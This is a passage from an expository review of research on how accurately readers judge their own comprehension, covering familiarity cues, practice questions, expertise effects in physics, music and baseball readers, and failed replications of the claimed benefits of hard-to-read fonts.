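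Illustrations can also make it harder for readers to tell which topics they have understood. In *Instructional Visuals Affect Students' Judgments of Drawing When Learning from Science Text* (2021), students studied four texts with or without visuals and rated how well they would do on a test, explain the material and draw it. The visuals didn't change comprehension, but they lowered relative accuracy, specifically for the drawing ratings. Someone who has just looked at a finished diagram may find it easy to imagine drawing one. In *Metacognitive Effects of Instructional Visuals*, Jaeger and Fiorella (2024) write that earlier research suggests most students don't get valid cues from visuals, and they investigated the question in four experiments with biology and chemistry texts.

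### Familiarity with the subject

Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers may judge their understanding of a text by how familiar they are with its general subject, instead of answering the harder question of what they learned from the text. Judging familiarity takes even less effort than noticing how the text reads.

Their third experiment tested the idea with 88 psychology students and 15 short texts. One group rated how familiar each text's central principle was, another tried to recall the principle, and a third rated their confidence and answered an inference question. The researchers used separate groups because someone who has just rated a text as familiar may feel obliged to sound confident. They then compared the groups' averages text by text. Familiarity correlated .66 with confidence but only .04 with scores on the inference questions. Multiplied together, as above, these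 figures imply almost no correlation between confidence and scores.

How well the second group recalled a text correlated at .40 with the third group's confidence. But people tended to recall familiar principles better, and when the researchers controlled for familiarity, the correlation between recall and confidence fell to −.03. When they controlled for recall, familiarity still correlated with confidence at .57.

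Each correlation is based on only 15 texts, so a result of .04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.5 and .5. The evidence that readers used familiarity is much stronger than the evidence that it was useless to them.

The ratings also don't show what the students found familiar, because the form quoted the principle from the text. They might have recognized the sentence without knowing much about the subject. In the next experiment, 19 students rated a principle's familiarity at 5.17 out of 6 when the form repeated it word for word and 4.59 when it gave a paraphrase, so the wording affected how familiar it seemed. But when 20 other students rated their confidence, the wording made no reliable difference (4.87 for the original and 4.95 for the paraphrase). Glenberg and colleagues concluded that confidence follows familiarity with the whole subject, although they admit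 reaching this conclusion by elimination.

Readers can judge their understanding of a text by how familiar its subject feels. This works when a set of texts covers several subjects, the reader knows much more about some of them than about others, and the subjects that feel familiar are the ones the reader knows. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers keep using this strategy because it works in such cases. It can't help with several texts on one subject, because the subject is equally familiar in all of them.

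### How much comes to mind

A reader might instead try to remember what a text said and judge by how much comes back. Koriat proposed that people do this with questions they can't answer at the moment, and that they go by how much they retrieve without checking whether it is right. Dunlosky and Thiede give the example of someone trying to name the capital of Washington State. The person remembers the word "emerald", an initial S and a place in the far northwest, and feels sure of recognizing the answer. These clues all fit Seattle, the "Emerald City", but the capital is Olympia. The same person may recall only the letter D when asked who wrote *Moll Flanders*, and feel much less sure, although both of Daniel Defoe's names start with D.

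The familiarity experiment gives little support to the idea that people judge their comprehension in ordinary reading by how much comes to mind. Glenberg and colleagues scored recall partly by counting words, correct or not, and the results were much the same as for accurate recall. But the students who rated their confidence had not tried to recall anything. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) conclude from their own experiments that people judging their comprehension don't spontaneously retrieve the material that the test will cover. When the researchers told them to retrieve it first, they learned much more, whereas judging alone usually led to no more learning than reading did. Readers may use the amount that comes to mind as a cue mainly when something prompts them to look for it.

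Completing a diagram is one such prompt. In experiments by van Loon and colleagues, which Noushad and colleagues summarize, students read about a chain of causes and effects and later filled in a row of empty boxes from memory. Students who gave more correct causal links tended to score higher on the test (a correlation of .53), and those who left more boxes empty tended to expect lower scores (−.64). Relative accuracy reached an average gamma of .56, about twice the usual figure. Van de Pol and colleagues found .43 among secondary school students.

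Noushad and colleagues asked 31 optometry students in Oman to think aloud while they completed five-box diagrams for six texts and predicted their scores. The students who predicted poorly had put more wrong answers in their diagrams, and the researchers think these answers probably made them overconfident. Students can easily notice an empty box, but a wrong answer looks the same to them as a right one. The better predictors tended to underestimate their scores. Similarly, Schommer and Surber found that overconfident readers wrote summaries that included many of the key ideas but got the meaning wrong. Noushad and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their study did little to test it because it had only 31 students and relied mainly on verbal evidence.

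### Answering a question first

One remedy for readers who rely on poor cues is to give them a better one. Glenberg and colleagues reasoned that students could use the difficulty of answering a practice question to predict their score. Their first attempts failed. Students answered two questions on each text about which ideas had appeared in it, predicted their score on further questions of this kind, and then took the test. Their average gamma was .03 higher than that of students who had no practice questions in one experiment, and .05 lower in another.

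The researchers suspected that the practice questions had tested different knowledge from the final ones. In three further experiments, students read 16 texts, answered one practice question on each and rated their confidence about the coming test. For each text, the test included the practice question, a paraphrase of it and a question on an unrelated idea from the text. Students didn't know that any practice question would be repeated. The correlations below are averages of each student's correlation between confidence and performance.

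| Experiment | Students | Practice questions answered correctly | Same question | Paraphrase | Unrelated idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 62% | .13 | .12 | .08 |
| Second, with easier questions | 38 | 78% | .26 | .07 | .04 |
| Third, with the text's ideas reworded | 37 | 73% | .27 | .11 | .18 |

Averaged over all the students, the correlation was about .21 for the repeated question and .10 for each of the others. Students thus learned something about the practice question from answering it, but almost nothing about the rest of the text. It did not even help with a paraphrase that had the same meaning as the original sentence. Glenberg and colleagues think the .18 for unrelated ideas in the third experiment was probably a chance result. They are likely right, but that is not a reason to leave it out of the average.

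The multiplication rule helps to explain the pattern. In the second experiment, confidence correlated at .31 with getting the practice question right. Getting it right correlated at .55 with getting the same question right later, but at only .12 with answering the paraphrase correctly. Multiplying .31 by each of these figures gives expected correlations of .17 and .04 between confidence and later performance. The observed correlations were somewhat higher, at .26 and .07, perhaps because students could sometimes tell a lucky guess from an answer they knew.

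All the students in these three experiments had a practice question, so the results don't compare practice with no practice. The two experiments that did make that comparison found no benefit. Glenberg and colleagues remain hopeful about questions that require more thought. A reader who struggles to draw one inference from a principle learns something about how well they understand it, and any other inference from that principle requires the same understanding. Students in 1985 improved after trying an inference question, which supports this. For a teacher or an editor, one correct answer to a factual question about a chapter is poor grounds for confidence in the rest of it.

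### The first text and the second reading

The texts a reader has just read can also change how the next one feels. Linderholm, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The Accuracy of Metacomprehension Judgments*, randomly assigned people to read a series of texts from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Those who started with the easy texts were worse at telling which texts they had understood. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants to put more effort into the task, and the order no longer mattered.

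Linderholm and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the opening text biases readers' later estimates unless they try to correct them. They connect this with the "optimum effort" hypothesis, which Xu and colleagues trace to early work showing that accuracy doesn't simply rise or fall with a text's difficulty. When reading seems easy, people may put in too little effort to notice where they are struggling. Reports and textbooks usually begin with a gentle introduction, so their readers may often be in the worse of the two conditions, though nobody in these experiments read a single continuous document.

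Rereading a text seems to help people judge how well they have understood it. In two experiments in *The rereading effect* (Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede, 2000), people read texts once or twice, rated their comprehension of each and took a test. In both, the ratings of people who had read twice matched their scores more closely. Rawson and colleagues had predicted this by combining the cue account with the theory that readers represent a text at several levels. On a first reading, people may feel difficulty mainly with words and sentences. By the second, they would have dealt with most of that, so the remaining difficulty would be a better sign of whether the ideas fit together. Similarly, further study of Koriat's word pairs made people better at telling which ones they would remember.

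Glenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Maki and Monson in 1985, that found no such benefit. People read the second half of a chapter once, twice in succession, or twice with an interval between the readings. The spacing affected test scores but not the accuracy of predictions, which was very low, at .12 for students with above-average scores and .06 for the others. The result may differ because Maki and Monson used two halves of one chapter instead of separate texts.

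### Texts on similar subjects

Most experiments on metacomprehension use texts on unrelated topics, such as volcanoes, antibiotics and monetary policy. In 2009, Griffin, Jee and Wiley gave the same people one set of texts on varied topics and another set all about baseball. The average correlation between predictions and scores was .32 for the varied set and .12 for the baseball set. The two sets also differed in other ways, and the researchers had designed the experiment for a different purpose.

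Psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago later tested the effect of similarity directly. In their first experiment, 160 students read six textbook excerpts of about 800 words each. One group read only excerpts on social psychology and closely related topics, such as conformity, cognitive dissonance and the placebo effect. The other group read three of the same excerpts and three from other parts of psychology, on language disorders, conditioning and intelligence testing. For each topic, the students then predicted how many of five inference questions they would answer correctly.

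The two groups predicted similar scores and got similar scores. Relative accuracy was at its usual level for the more varied set, but it was significantly lower for the similar set, where it did not differ reliably from zero. This difference is striking because the two sets shared half of their texts, and even the varied texts came from a single introductory textbook.

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that students had confused similar topics when they saw only a list of titles. In it, 203 students read either six biology excerpts or six texts on mixed scientific and social topics, and the biology group also rated each text immediately after reading it. That group's average correlation was about the same for these immediate ratings (.09) as for ratings made at the end (.06). The size of the reported effect implies a correlation of around .3 for the mixed set. This comparison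 is harder to interpret than the first because the biology texts were longer and produced lower scores, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for scores and predictions.

Students who read similar texts were about as overconfident on average as the others. In the first experiment, about two thirds of each group expected to do better than they did. But the students with similar texts were less able to say which topics they had understood. The researchers suggest that similar texts blur together in memory. The familiarity account could also explain the difference, since readers can't use their knowledge of a subject to rank texts that all belong to it.

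If similarity has this effect generally, the usual average correlation of about .25 is too high for much real reading, such as a student preparing several chapters for one course or a professional reading a single report. The sections of a long document usually share a subject, author, style and layout, so familiarity and ease will vary little from one section to the next, and any variation may be unrelated to understanding. Experiments with several sections of one longer passage have also found correlations close to zero.

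A reader with time to reread only part of a long report therefore has little reason to trust the feeling that some sections were clear and others were not. It is probably better to choose the sections where an error would matter most.

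## Physics and music students: does expertise make readers better judges of their understanding?

Glenberg and Epstein's early results did not match their own experience of reading, in which they felt they could usually tell what they had understood. They then noticed that the texts they were thinking of were all in their own areas of expertise, whereas their participants had read short passages on unrelated subjects. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), they tested whether readers judge their own understanding well in a subject they know, using students of physics and music.

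The 70 participants, recruited in Madison, Wisconsin, had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory, and 50 of them gave usable data for every analysis. Few were experts in the ordinary sense. On average, these 50 had taken 2.6 physics courses and 2.8 music courses, although one had taken 11 in physics and one 15 in music.

A graduate student in each subject wrote 16 one-paragraph texts at an introductory level. Participants read all 32, half on each of two days, with physics and music alternating. One text explained organic unity, a 19th-century theory that compared a piece of music to a living body, in which every part is essential. After reading the day's 16 texts, participants rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge an inference about the theory. They then marked an inference true or false and rated their confidence in that answer. Next,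 they rated how confident they were that they could judge another inference from the same principle, and then judged it. The table gives the average gamma for each rating.

| When students rated their confidence | Music texts | Physics texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | .06 | .02 |
| After answering it, about that answer | .42 | .36 |
| Before the second question | .06 | .02 |

Only the ratings of answers already given did reliably better than chance. A gamma of .42 means that students ordered 71% of untied pairs correctly, compared with 53% for a gamma of .06. Both ratings refer to the same true-or-false answers, so a poor test can't fully explain why the predictions failed. But rating an answer is also easier than predicting one, because students who have just answered know what the question was and whether anything relevant came to mind.

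Answering one question didn't help students predict their performance on the next, although it had helped in the 1985 experiments. Glenberg and Epstein think this is because the new students went back to judging by something other than the text.

### Rating the field instead of the text

The researchers also calculated gamma across all 16 texts from each day, combining physics and music. It averaged .18 on the first day and .30 on the second, both reliably above zero. Students who could not tell which texts they had understood within either subject could apparently do somewhat better when the subjects were mixed.

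Glenberg and Epstein suspected that students were classifying themselves as physics or music students and giving higher ratings to texts in their own field. People do score higher in the field they have studied, so a student who did this would get a positive gamma across the physics and music texts combined, even without judging how well they understood each text.

To test this, they tried to reproduce the students' accuracy from their course records alone. They had already fitted equations relating confidence to courses taken:

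confidence in a music text = 4.75 + 0.10 × music courses − 0.13 × physics courses

confidence in a physics text = 4.53 − 0.08 × music courses + 0.16 × physics courses

For a student with five physics courses and no music courses, the equations give a rating of 4.10 for every music text and 5.33 for every physics text. The researchers replaced each student's 32 ratings with that student's two values from the equations and calculated gamma again. Among the 43 students with enough data, gamma averaged .22, compared with .20 for the students' own ratings. Students with a higher gamma from the equations also tended to have a higher one from their own ratings (a correlation of .57).

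The equations predicted the answers as well as the readers' confidence did, even though they contain no information about what anyone understood. Glenberg and Epstein concluded that students had based their confidence on their field and not on their grasp of the text. At the end of the experiment, students also rated how familiar they were with each text's topic. These ratings correlated with confidence at .63, but they had a gamma of .23 with the answers and predicted them no better than the course records did.

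The comparison slightly favors the equations. They give every text in a field the same rating, so gamma excludes pairs within a field as ties. The students' .20 includes those pairs, on which their ratings were almost useless. Their ratings must therefore have done better than .20, perhaps around .3, on pairs of one music text and one physics text. Students may have noticed something about the texts, or they may have known more about their abilities than could be inferred from the number of courses they had taken. With 43 students, a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

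The design probably encouraged students to think about their field, since they knew they had been chosen for their courses and the subject switched between physics and music with every page. Glenberg and Epstein acknowledge this, and suggest that readers judge their understanding by their expertise whenever a text clearly belongs to a field in which they do or don't consider themselves expert, as is true of what many professionals read.

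Good judgment did not seem to be a stable trait either. Students who were confident on the first day tended to be confident on the second (a correlation of .84), but their gammas on the two days were unrelated (−.03). But sixteen true-or-false answers give only a very rough gamma for each person, so this experiment could easily have missed real differences between people.

### Did more physics courses make students worse judges?

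Other researchers mostly cite the 1987 experiment for a different result, that students who had taken more physics courses seemed worse at judging which physics texts they had understood. The fitted equation predicts a gamma of .32, close to the usual average in this research, for someone with an average number of music courses and no physics courses. The prediction falls to .02 for someone with an average number of both. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable rate their knowledge of the field, while others have to examine what they understood of the text. They had no direct evidence of how the less experienced students made their ratings.

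Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006), in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, counted more than 100 citations of the claim that expertise makes readers' judgments of their comprehension less accurate, and knew of no replication. In Glenberg and Epstein's data, each additional physics course was associated with a drop of .117 in gamma for physics texts and a rise of .012 for music texts. They also pointed out that Glenberg and Epstein had shown that these two slopes differed from each other, but had never tested whether the slope for physics texts differed from zero. Two slopes can differ reliably when one is slightly above zero and the other slightly below, and in that case neither would be strong evidence of an effect.

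This criticism is correct, but the missing test would probably have supported the original claim. Glenberg and Epstein published the spread of the gammas and of the numbers of courses, and the correlation between physics and music courses. Calculated from those figures, the slope for physics texts is about three standard errors below zero, and courses account for roughly a sixth of the variation in gamma. Jee and colleagues also complained that the 1987 paper gave no measure of how well the equations fit. By this rough calculation, the fit was modest but not negligible.

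There are better reasons to doubt the result. Music courses showed no similar pattern, so the claim about expertise is based on only one of the two subjects. That claim also depends heavily on students who made very few mistakes. According to the paper's equation, a student with eight physics courses and no music courses would answer about 95% of the physics questions correctly, or less than one mistake in 16. Such a student's gamma depends almost entirely on how he or she happened to rate the text with the mistake. A straight line also can't describe the most experienced students, because for someone with 11 physics courses it predicts a gamma of about −.97, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

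Jee and colleagues also object to using a single true-or-false question per text. For example, one inference about organic unity stated that, according to the theory, "it is not possible to improve some compositions by deleting specific parts." This could mean that some pieces can't be improved by cutting, which the theory implies for successful works, or that no piece can, which the theory doesn't imply, so a student who understood the theory perfectly might still hesitate. Glenberg and Epstein did try averaging the two questions on each text, but the gammas stayed near zero, at .06 for music and −.05 for physics.

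### Baseball fans reading about baseball

Jee and colleagues chose baseball for their own experiment because knowing a lot about it has no obvious connection with intelligence or reading ability. Students in Chicago read five baseball texts of about 400 words each, on subjects such as corked bats and the crack of the bat, and five texts on general topics such as the potato famine. They predicted how many of five short-answer questions they would get right on each text, took the tests, and then completed a 45-question quiz on baseball. The researchers wrote the test questions so that even an expert would have to read the text to answer them. Of the 114 students, 98 gave usable data.

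Students who knew more about baseball understood the baseball texts better (a correlation of .61 between quiz and test scores) and expected to (.54). But they were no better or worse at telling which baseball texts they had understood. Relative accuracy was ordinary, with an average gamma of .20, and its correlation with baseball knowledge was −.076, which did not differ reliably from zero. Knowledge therefore accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in relative accuracy. (Jee and colleagues write "less than 0.1%", which is a slip.)

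With 98 readers, this result is compatible with a true correlation from about −.27 to .12. That range excludes a decline as steep as the one for physics texts, where the correlation works out at roughly −.4, but it doesn't exclude a small decline. The sample also had few real experts. A third of the students scored 5 or less on the quiz, and only 17 scored above 30.

Students who knew more about baseball, by contrast, had better absolute accuracy, with a correlation of .25. The students were underconfident on average, predicting 2.5 correct answers per text and giving 3.1. By an estimate from the published averages and correlations, a reader with a quiz score of zero would predict about 1.8 correct answers and give 2.5, while a reader with a score of 40 would predict 3.7 and give 4.1. The difference in accuracy seems to arise mainly because readers who knew little about baseball learned more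 from a text about it than they expected.

In their 2009 experiment, Griffin, Jee and Wiley also compared people with high and low baseball knowledge, using texts about baseball and texts on varied topics. Again, relative accuracy did not depend on expertise. This supports the earlier finding, though less than a replication by a different team in a different subject area would.

### The topics people know best

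Psychologists at Texas Tech University found what looks like the opposite for absolute accuracy. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) discusses an earlier study there in which Shanks and Serra had students rank ten academic subjects from best known to least known. The students then studied ten textbook facts from each subject and judged how likely they were to remember each one. They remembered more facts from the subjects they knew best, but their expectations rose even more, so they were most overconfident about those subjects.

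The 2023 studies repeated this and looked for the cause. Warning students not to judge a fact by how well they knew its subject made no difference. The extra overconfidence disappeared when students studied facts from all ten subjects mixed together, and also when each student studied facts from only one subject. In the original procedure, students studied one subject at a time, and the researchers think this may have made facts in a familiar subject feel easier to learn, or made the subject more noticeable. A report or textbook that treats one topic per chapter is more like the original procedure than the mixed one.

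The baseball and Texas Tech results are less contradictory than they seem. In both, expectations rose somewhat faster with knowledge than performance did, though for the baseball readers this relies on the estimate above. Baseball readers with little knowledge were underconfident, so the faster rise brought the fans' expectations closer to their scores. The Texas Tech students expected to recall about 50% of the facts and recalled about 25%, so the faster rise put the more knowledgeable students' expectations further from their scores. Knowledge can therefore improve or worsen absolute accuracy, depending on whether the test is easier or harder than people expect.

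Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, give another reason for caution about absolute accuracy, which is that anything that changes a person's score also changes this measure. If every student in a class predicts 80% without thinking, those who score 80% will look like perfect judges and those who score 40% will look badly overconfident, although none of them has shown any insight. Knowledge raises scores, so it can make people look better or worse at judging themselves without changing how they judge.

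Relative accuracy in the Texas Tech studies was above chance but was not reliably related to how well students knew the subject. This was true even in the last study, where 160 students each learned 20 facts from one subject, a design that should have made a relationship easier to find.

### Remembering what one expected to forget

Some memory experiments support the idea that people who know more are slightly worse at judging themselves. Witherby, Carpenter and Smith (2023), in *Exploring the relationship between prior knowledge and metacognitive monitoring accuracy*, tested students' knowledge of American football and cooking, then taught them invented facts about both, which no one could have learned before. Two of these were that the Super Bowl trophy costs $65,000 and that the Tampa Bay Buccaneers' mascot was originally called Pirate Pete.

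Students who knew more about a subject were worse at predicting which new facts about it they would remember. In two of the four experiments, students also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it, and the accuracy of these ratings was unrelated to prior knowledge. Glenberg and Epstein found the same pattern in 1987. Students who had taken more physics courses made worse predictions about physics texts, but they were no worse at judging the answers they had already given.

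The knowledgeable students' predictions were less accurate mainly because they remembered more of the facts they had expected to forget. This error is much milder than the illusion of knowing. A football fan who doubts they will remember a trivial detail, and then does, has at most studied a little more than necessary.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who are good at learning in general. They combined 43 sets of results from 2,406 people who had studied words, word pairs or pictures and predicted what they would recall. Those who recalled more had slightly lower relative accuracy (a correlation of −.10). In a new experiment with 102 students in Tianjin, the researchers measured learning ability by how well students remembered details of 30 paintings, and relative accuracy by their predictions about 20 Swahili words. The correlation was −.23, so the pattern doesn't arise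 only from using the same test scores twice. In a preregistered experiment, 481 people studied 30 Swahili words, and the correlation was −.27 when both measures came from that task.

A better memory can lower gamma. In an invented example, two students each study 20 words, expecting to remember ten and forget ten. The stronger student recalls nine of the ten they expected to remember and six of the others. The weaker student recalls five of the ten they expected to remember and one of the others.

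| | Recalled, of ten expected to remember | Recalled, of ten expected to forget | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 9 | 6 | .71 |
| Weaker student | 5 | 1 | .80 |

The stronger student has the lower gamma because of the six words that student had given up on. But nine of the ten words the stronger student felt sure of were safe to stop studying, compared with five of the weaker student's ten. The stronger student's confidence is therefore the better guide to what no longer needs study.

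For this reason, the title of Hu and colleagues' paper is too strong, as is their statement that expert learners have "monitoring deficits". In the preregistered experiment, the lowest-scoring quarter were slightly better than the top quarter at ranking the words by how likely they were to recall them. But they overestimated their overall recall by 32 percentage points, while the top quarter underestimated theirs by 13.

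These experiments also used isolated facts and words, which people either recall or don't, whereas understanding a text is a matter of degree. No one has shown that knowledgeable readers are more likely to understand texts they thought they hadn't understood. If they are, the effect was too small for Jee and colleagues to detect, since their estimate of −.076 is close to the −.10 from the memory studies.

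The type of test can also distort these comparisons. Hu and colleagues left out experiments with multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses weaken the connection between predictions and scores, and weaker students guess more often. Guessing therefore exaggerates how much better knowledgeable people are at judging their understanding. Guessing on the 1987 experiment's true-or-false questions would tend to favor the physics students, so it can't easily explain why they looked worse.

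### Confidence in a whole subject

People also judge how well they know a subject overall, without ranking particular texts or facts. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Expertise made people more confident, but after writing they were surprised by how limited their understanding was. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overrated themselves on topics related to what they had studied in depth. Someone with a degree in a subject may remember being able to explain it and not notice how much they have since forgotten.

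The studies so far relied on existing differences in knowledge or ability, between people or between the subjects one person knew, which may have come with other differences. In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) instead changed what people knew by randomly assigning them to read about natural selection or comets. Both texts were 1,141 words long and came from introductory textbooks. Before and after reading, participants rated their knowledge of natural selection on several 100-point scales.

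In the first experiment, with 229 adults, confidence rose by 13 points among those who read about natural selection and hardly changed among those who read about comets. Ending the text with a warning that most non-experts don't understand natural selection well made no reliable difference. A second experiment, with 452 adults, added a 24-question test. Confidence rose by 12 points among those who read about natural selection and by 1 point among the others. The natural selection readers also scored 12 out of 24 on the test, compared with 10 for the others, a difference of about 8 percentage points.

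Confidence and knowledge rose together, and the text on natural selection did not reliably increase overconfidence. Confidence exceeded test scores by 16.6 points among those who read it and by 13.7 among those who read about comets. Given the uncertainty in the data, the text could still have increased overconfidence by as much as about 8 points. The 16.6-point gap has no clear meaning by itself, because the confidence ratings included comparisons with other people's knowledge and were not predictions of a test score.

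Taking the same test before reading reduced the gap between confidence and performance from 19.0 to 11.1 points, mainly because people learned more and scored higher later. Their confidence changed little, although Withall and colleagues had expected a hard test to lower it.

### Where knowledge helps

The most dependable benefit of expertise is that experts understand more. In the baseball experiment, knowledge correlated far more strongly with test scores than with either the relative or the absolute accuracy of readers' predictions. A physicist is more likely than other readers to understand a physics report correctly, even if the physicist is no better at saying which parts were clear.

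Knowledge also helps people judge which fields they will understand better. A physicist can predict, before reading either, that a paper on optics will be easier to follow than one on harmony, and will usually be right. This ability is useful when an editor is assigning reviewers but, like familiarity with a subject, it can't help the physicist decide which of several optics papers to reread.

Expertise could, in principle, give readers better cues for judging their understanding, because an expert knows what a complete argument in the field looks like and might notice a missing step in their own understanding. The studies of reading found no sign that students with more courses or fans with more knowledge did this without prompting. But most participants were undergraduates reading introductory paragraphs or short articles, so the studies can't settle the question for people who have spent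 a career in a subject. Experts may also have few chances to notice a gap when reading beginners' texts, because they find little in them difficult.

Asking readers about answers they have already given seems to avoid the problem. In the 1987 study, students rated their answers fairly accurately whatever courses they had taken, and prior knowledge didn't affect these ratings in the football and cooking experiments either. An editor could therefore learn more by asking an expert reviewer a specific question about a chapter, and how sure they are of their answer, than by asking how well they understood the chapter. The reviewer's confidence would apply only to that answer, though.

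## Hard-to-read fonts: lower confidence, and effects that failed to replicate

If easy reading makes people too sure that they have understood a text, hard-to-read print should make them less sure, and might prompt them to think more carefully. Psychologists call this feeling of difficulty "disfluency". Researchers have tested whether it improves reasoning and learning, whether it helps people notice errors, and whether it lowers their confidence at all. The answers differ, but popular accounts often treat them as a single finding.

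Much of the interest began with Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the student has to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer 100 comes to mind at once, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines also need five minutes.

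Half of the students read the problems in black 12-point type and half in pale gray 10-point italics. Those who read the gray italics solved an average of 2.45 of the three problems, compared with 1.90 for the others, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (p = .03). Alter and colleagues proposed that these students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and therefore thought harder.

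### Reasoning

In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.42 problems in a hard-to-read font and 1.43 in a normal one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard font to 0.05 more, while the original experiment found 0.55 more. None of the 16 repeats found a significant benefit.

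One online experiment supplied 70% of these participants, and people answering for a dollar may not try very hard. But the effect is still absent without that experiment. The averages for the other 16 experiments, calculated from the published results, are 1.53 in the hard font and 1.57 in the normal one.

The original result came entirely from the widget problem, which 16 of the 20 students with the hard font solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the students with the normal font had done unusually badly, probably by chance. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if those students had solved the problem at the usual Princeton rate, the difference between the fonts would have been far from significant (p = .36).

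Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied in 2013 that a hard font can help only people who are able to benefit from extra thought. This condition is reasonable, since reflection won't help someone who can't solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues tested it in several ways, most directly with hints. After people had answered, the researchers told them that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this help, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. On their first attempt, they had averaged 2.45 correct answers in the hard font and 2.46 in the normal one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, likewise found no benefit at any level of numeracy.

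The defenders also made a weaker claim, that disfluency prompts analytic thinking without always making it more accurate. This claim has a little support. In the four experiments that recorded times, people took about 53 seconds with a hard font and 50 with a normal one, and the extra time came from those who did best on an intelligence test. They may have been thinking harder, or just reading more slowly. Another experiment measured people's pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and found no effect of the font.

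Evidence from other reasoning tasks is not much stronger. The 2007 paper also reported that a hard font helped people judge syllogisms in which logic conflicts with what they believe, but it gave data for only two of these syllogisms and set aside four others as too easy or too hard. Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication and four failures. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, included the syllogism task and found no benefit.

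A small effect on football bets did reappear. Gamblers tend to bet on the favorite even when the terms of the bet cancel out its advantage. Across 12,449 responses, 60.0% of people who read the question in a hard font backed the favorite, compared with 61.5% of those who read it in a normal font (p = .07). The difference was reliable only when the question asked whether they would bet on the favorite, and it disappeared when they chose between the two teams. The difference could also have arisen because a few more people found the hard font tiresome to read and answered at random.

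### Learning

The best-known evidence on hard-to-read fonts and learning is a 2011 paper by Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan. People remembered material better in fonts such as Comic Sans and Monotype Corsiva, in the laboratory and in high school classes in several subjects, according to *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (Geller, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). The Team W (2024), a design blog, adds that students given the hard fonts scored higher on their regular classroom tests and liked their courses no less. In Discover's *How Fonts Affect Learning and Memory*, Oppenheimer explains that a hard font makes readers concentrate on material they would otherwise skim.

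The idea that hard-to-read fonts improve memory was more promising than the idea that they improve reasoning, since reading words slowly could help someone remember them without helping them solve a problem. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues thought the balance of evidence favored a benefit for memory. Later work has mostly counted against it. Xie, Zhou and Liu's 2018 meta-analysis of experiments on learning from text reported null effects of disfluency on learning outcomes.

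The same year, a team at RMIT University in Australia released Sans Forgetica, a font with slanted letters and gaps in the strokes. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologists, marketers and designers who made it said it could boost memory. The reader has to fill in the missing parts of each letter, and people often remember things better when they have to produce part of the answer themselves.

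Independent tests of Sans Forgetica have mostly found that it does not improve memory. In four experiments reported in *Reading Information in “Sans Forgetica” Does Not Help People to Learn*, Hall, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that people thought the font harder to read than Arial but did not remember more. For *Distinctive Sans Forgetica font does not benefit memory accuracy*, Huff, Maxwell and Mitchell (2022) ran four more experiments, in which nearly 300 people studied lists of related words. The font affected neither correct memories nor false memories of words that were not on the lists. However, in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, Cui and Liu (2022) found that people recognized more of the words they had studied in Sans Forgetica.

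*Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension* (Roberts, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes one experiment that used Sans Forgetica and tested understanding of short passages, rather than recognition of single words. The 64 participants answered 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading in Sans Forgetica and 77% after reading in an ordinary font. There was no sign that the font helped on either factual or inferential questions.

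A longer text gave much the same result. In *Demotivated, but still attentive* (Tietz, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 151 people, nearly all students, read a 2,780-word German article on evolution, one sentence at a time. One group read it in black Arial, another in smaller gray Comic Sans italics, and a third in a gray script font that readers found very hard to read. The groups answered 56%, 52% and 50% of the comprehension questions correctly, in that order. These differences were not reliable, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by about seven to one. The font also did not change how often readers' minds wandered, although a 2017 experiment had found less mind wandering with the same gray Comic Sans. It did affect motivation, which was 4.3 on a six-point scale with Arial and 3.6 with the script font.

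Defenders of the effect now look for the conditions in which it appears. Geller and colleagues list several candidates from earlier work. The print should be only moderately hard to read. Good spellers may gain more than poor ones. The benefit is larger when people don't expect a test, perhaps because those who do already read carefully. In their own 2025 experiments, people judged whether strings of letters were words and then took a surprise memory test. They remembered heavily blurred words better than clear ones, but slight blurring didn't help. In another experiment, the gain appeared only for common words.

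Severe blurring probably does help people remember some isolated words. But as Geller and colleagues recognize, this is nearly useless for study, because the benefit appears when people don't expect a test, and students usually do. They also report that the benefit disappears when researchers ask people to predict how well they will remember each item. If so, students who stop to judge what they have learned would lose the benefit.

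### Noticing errors

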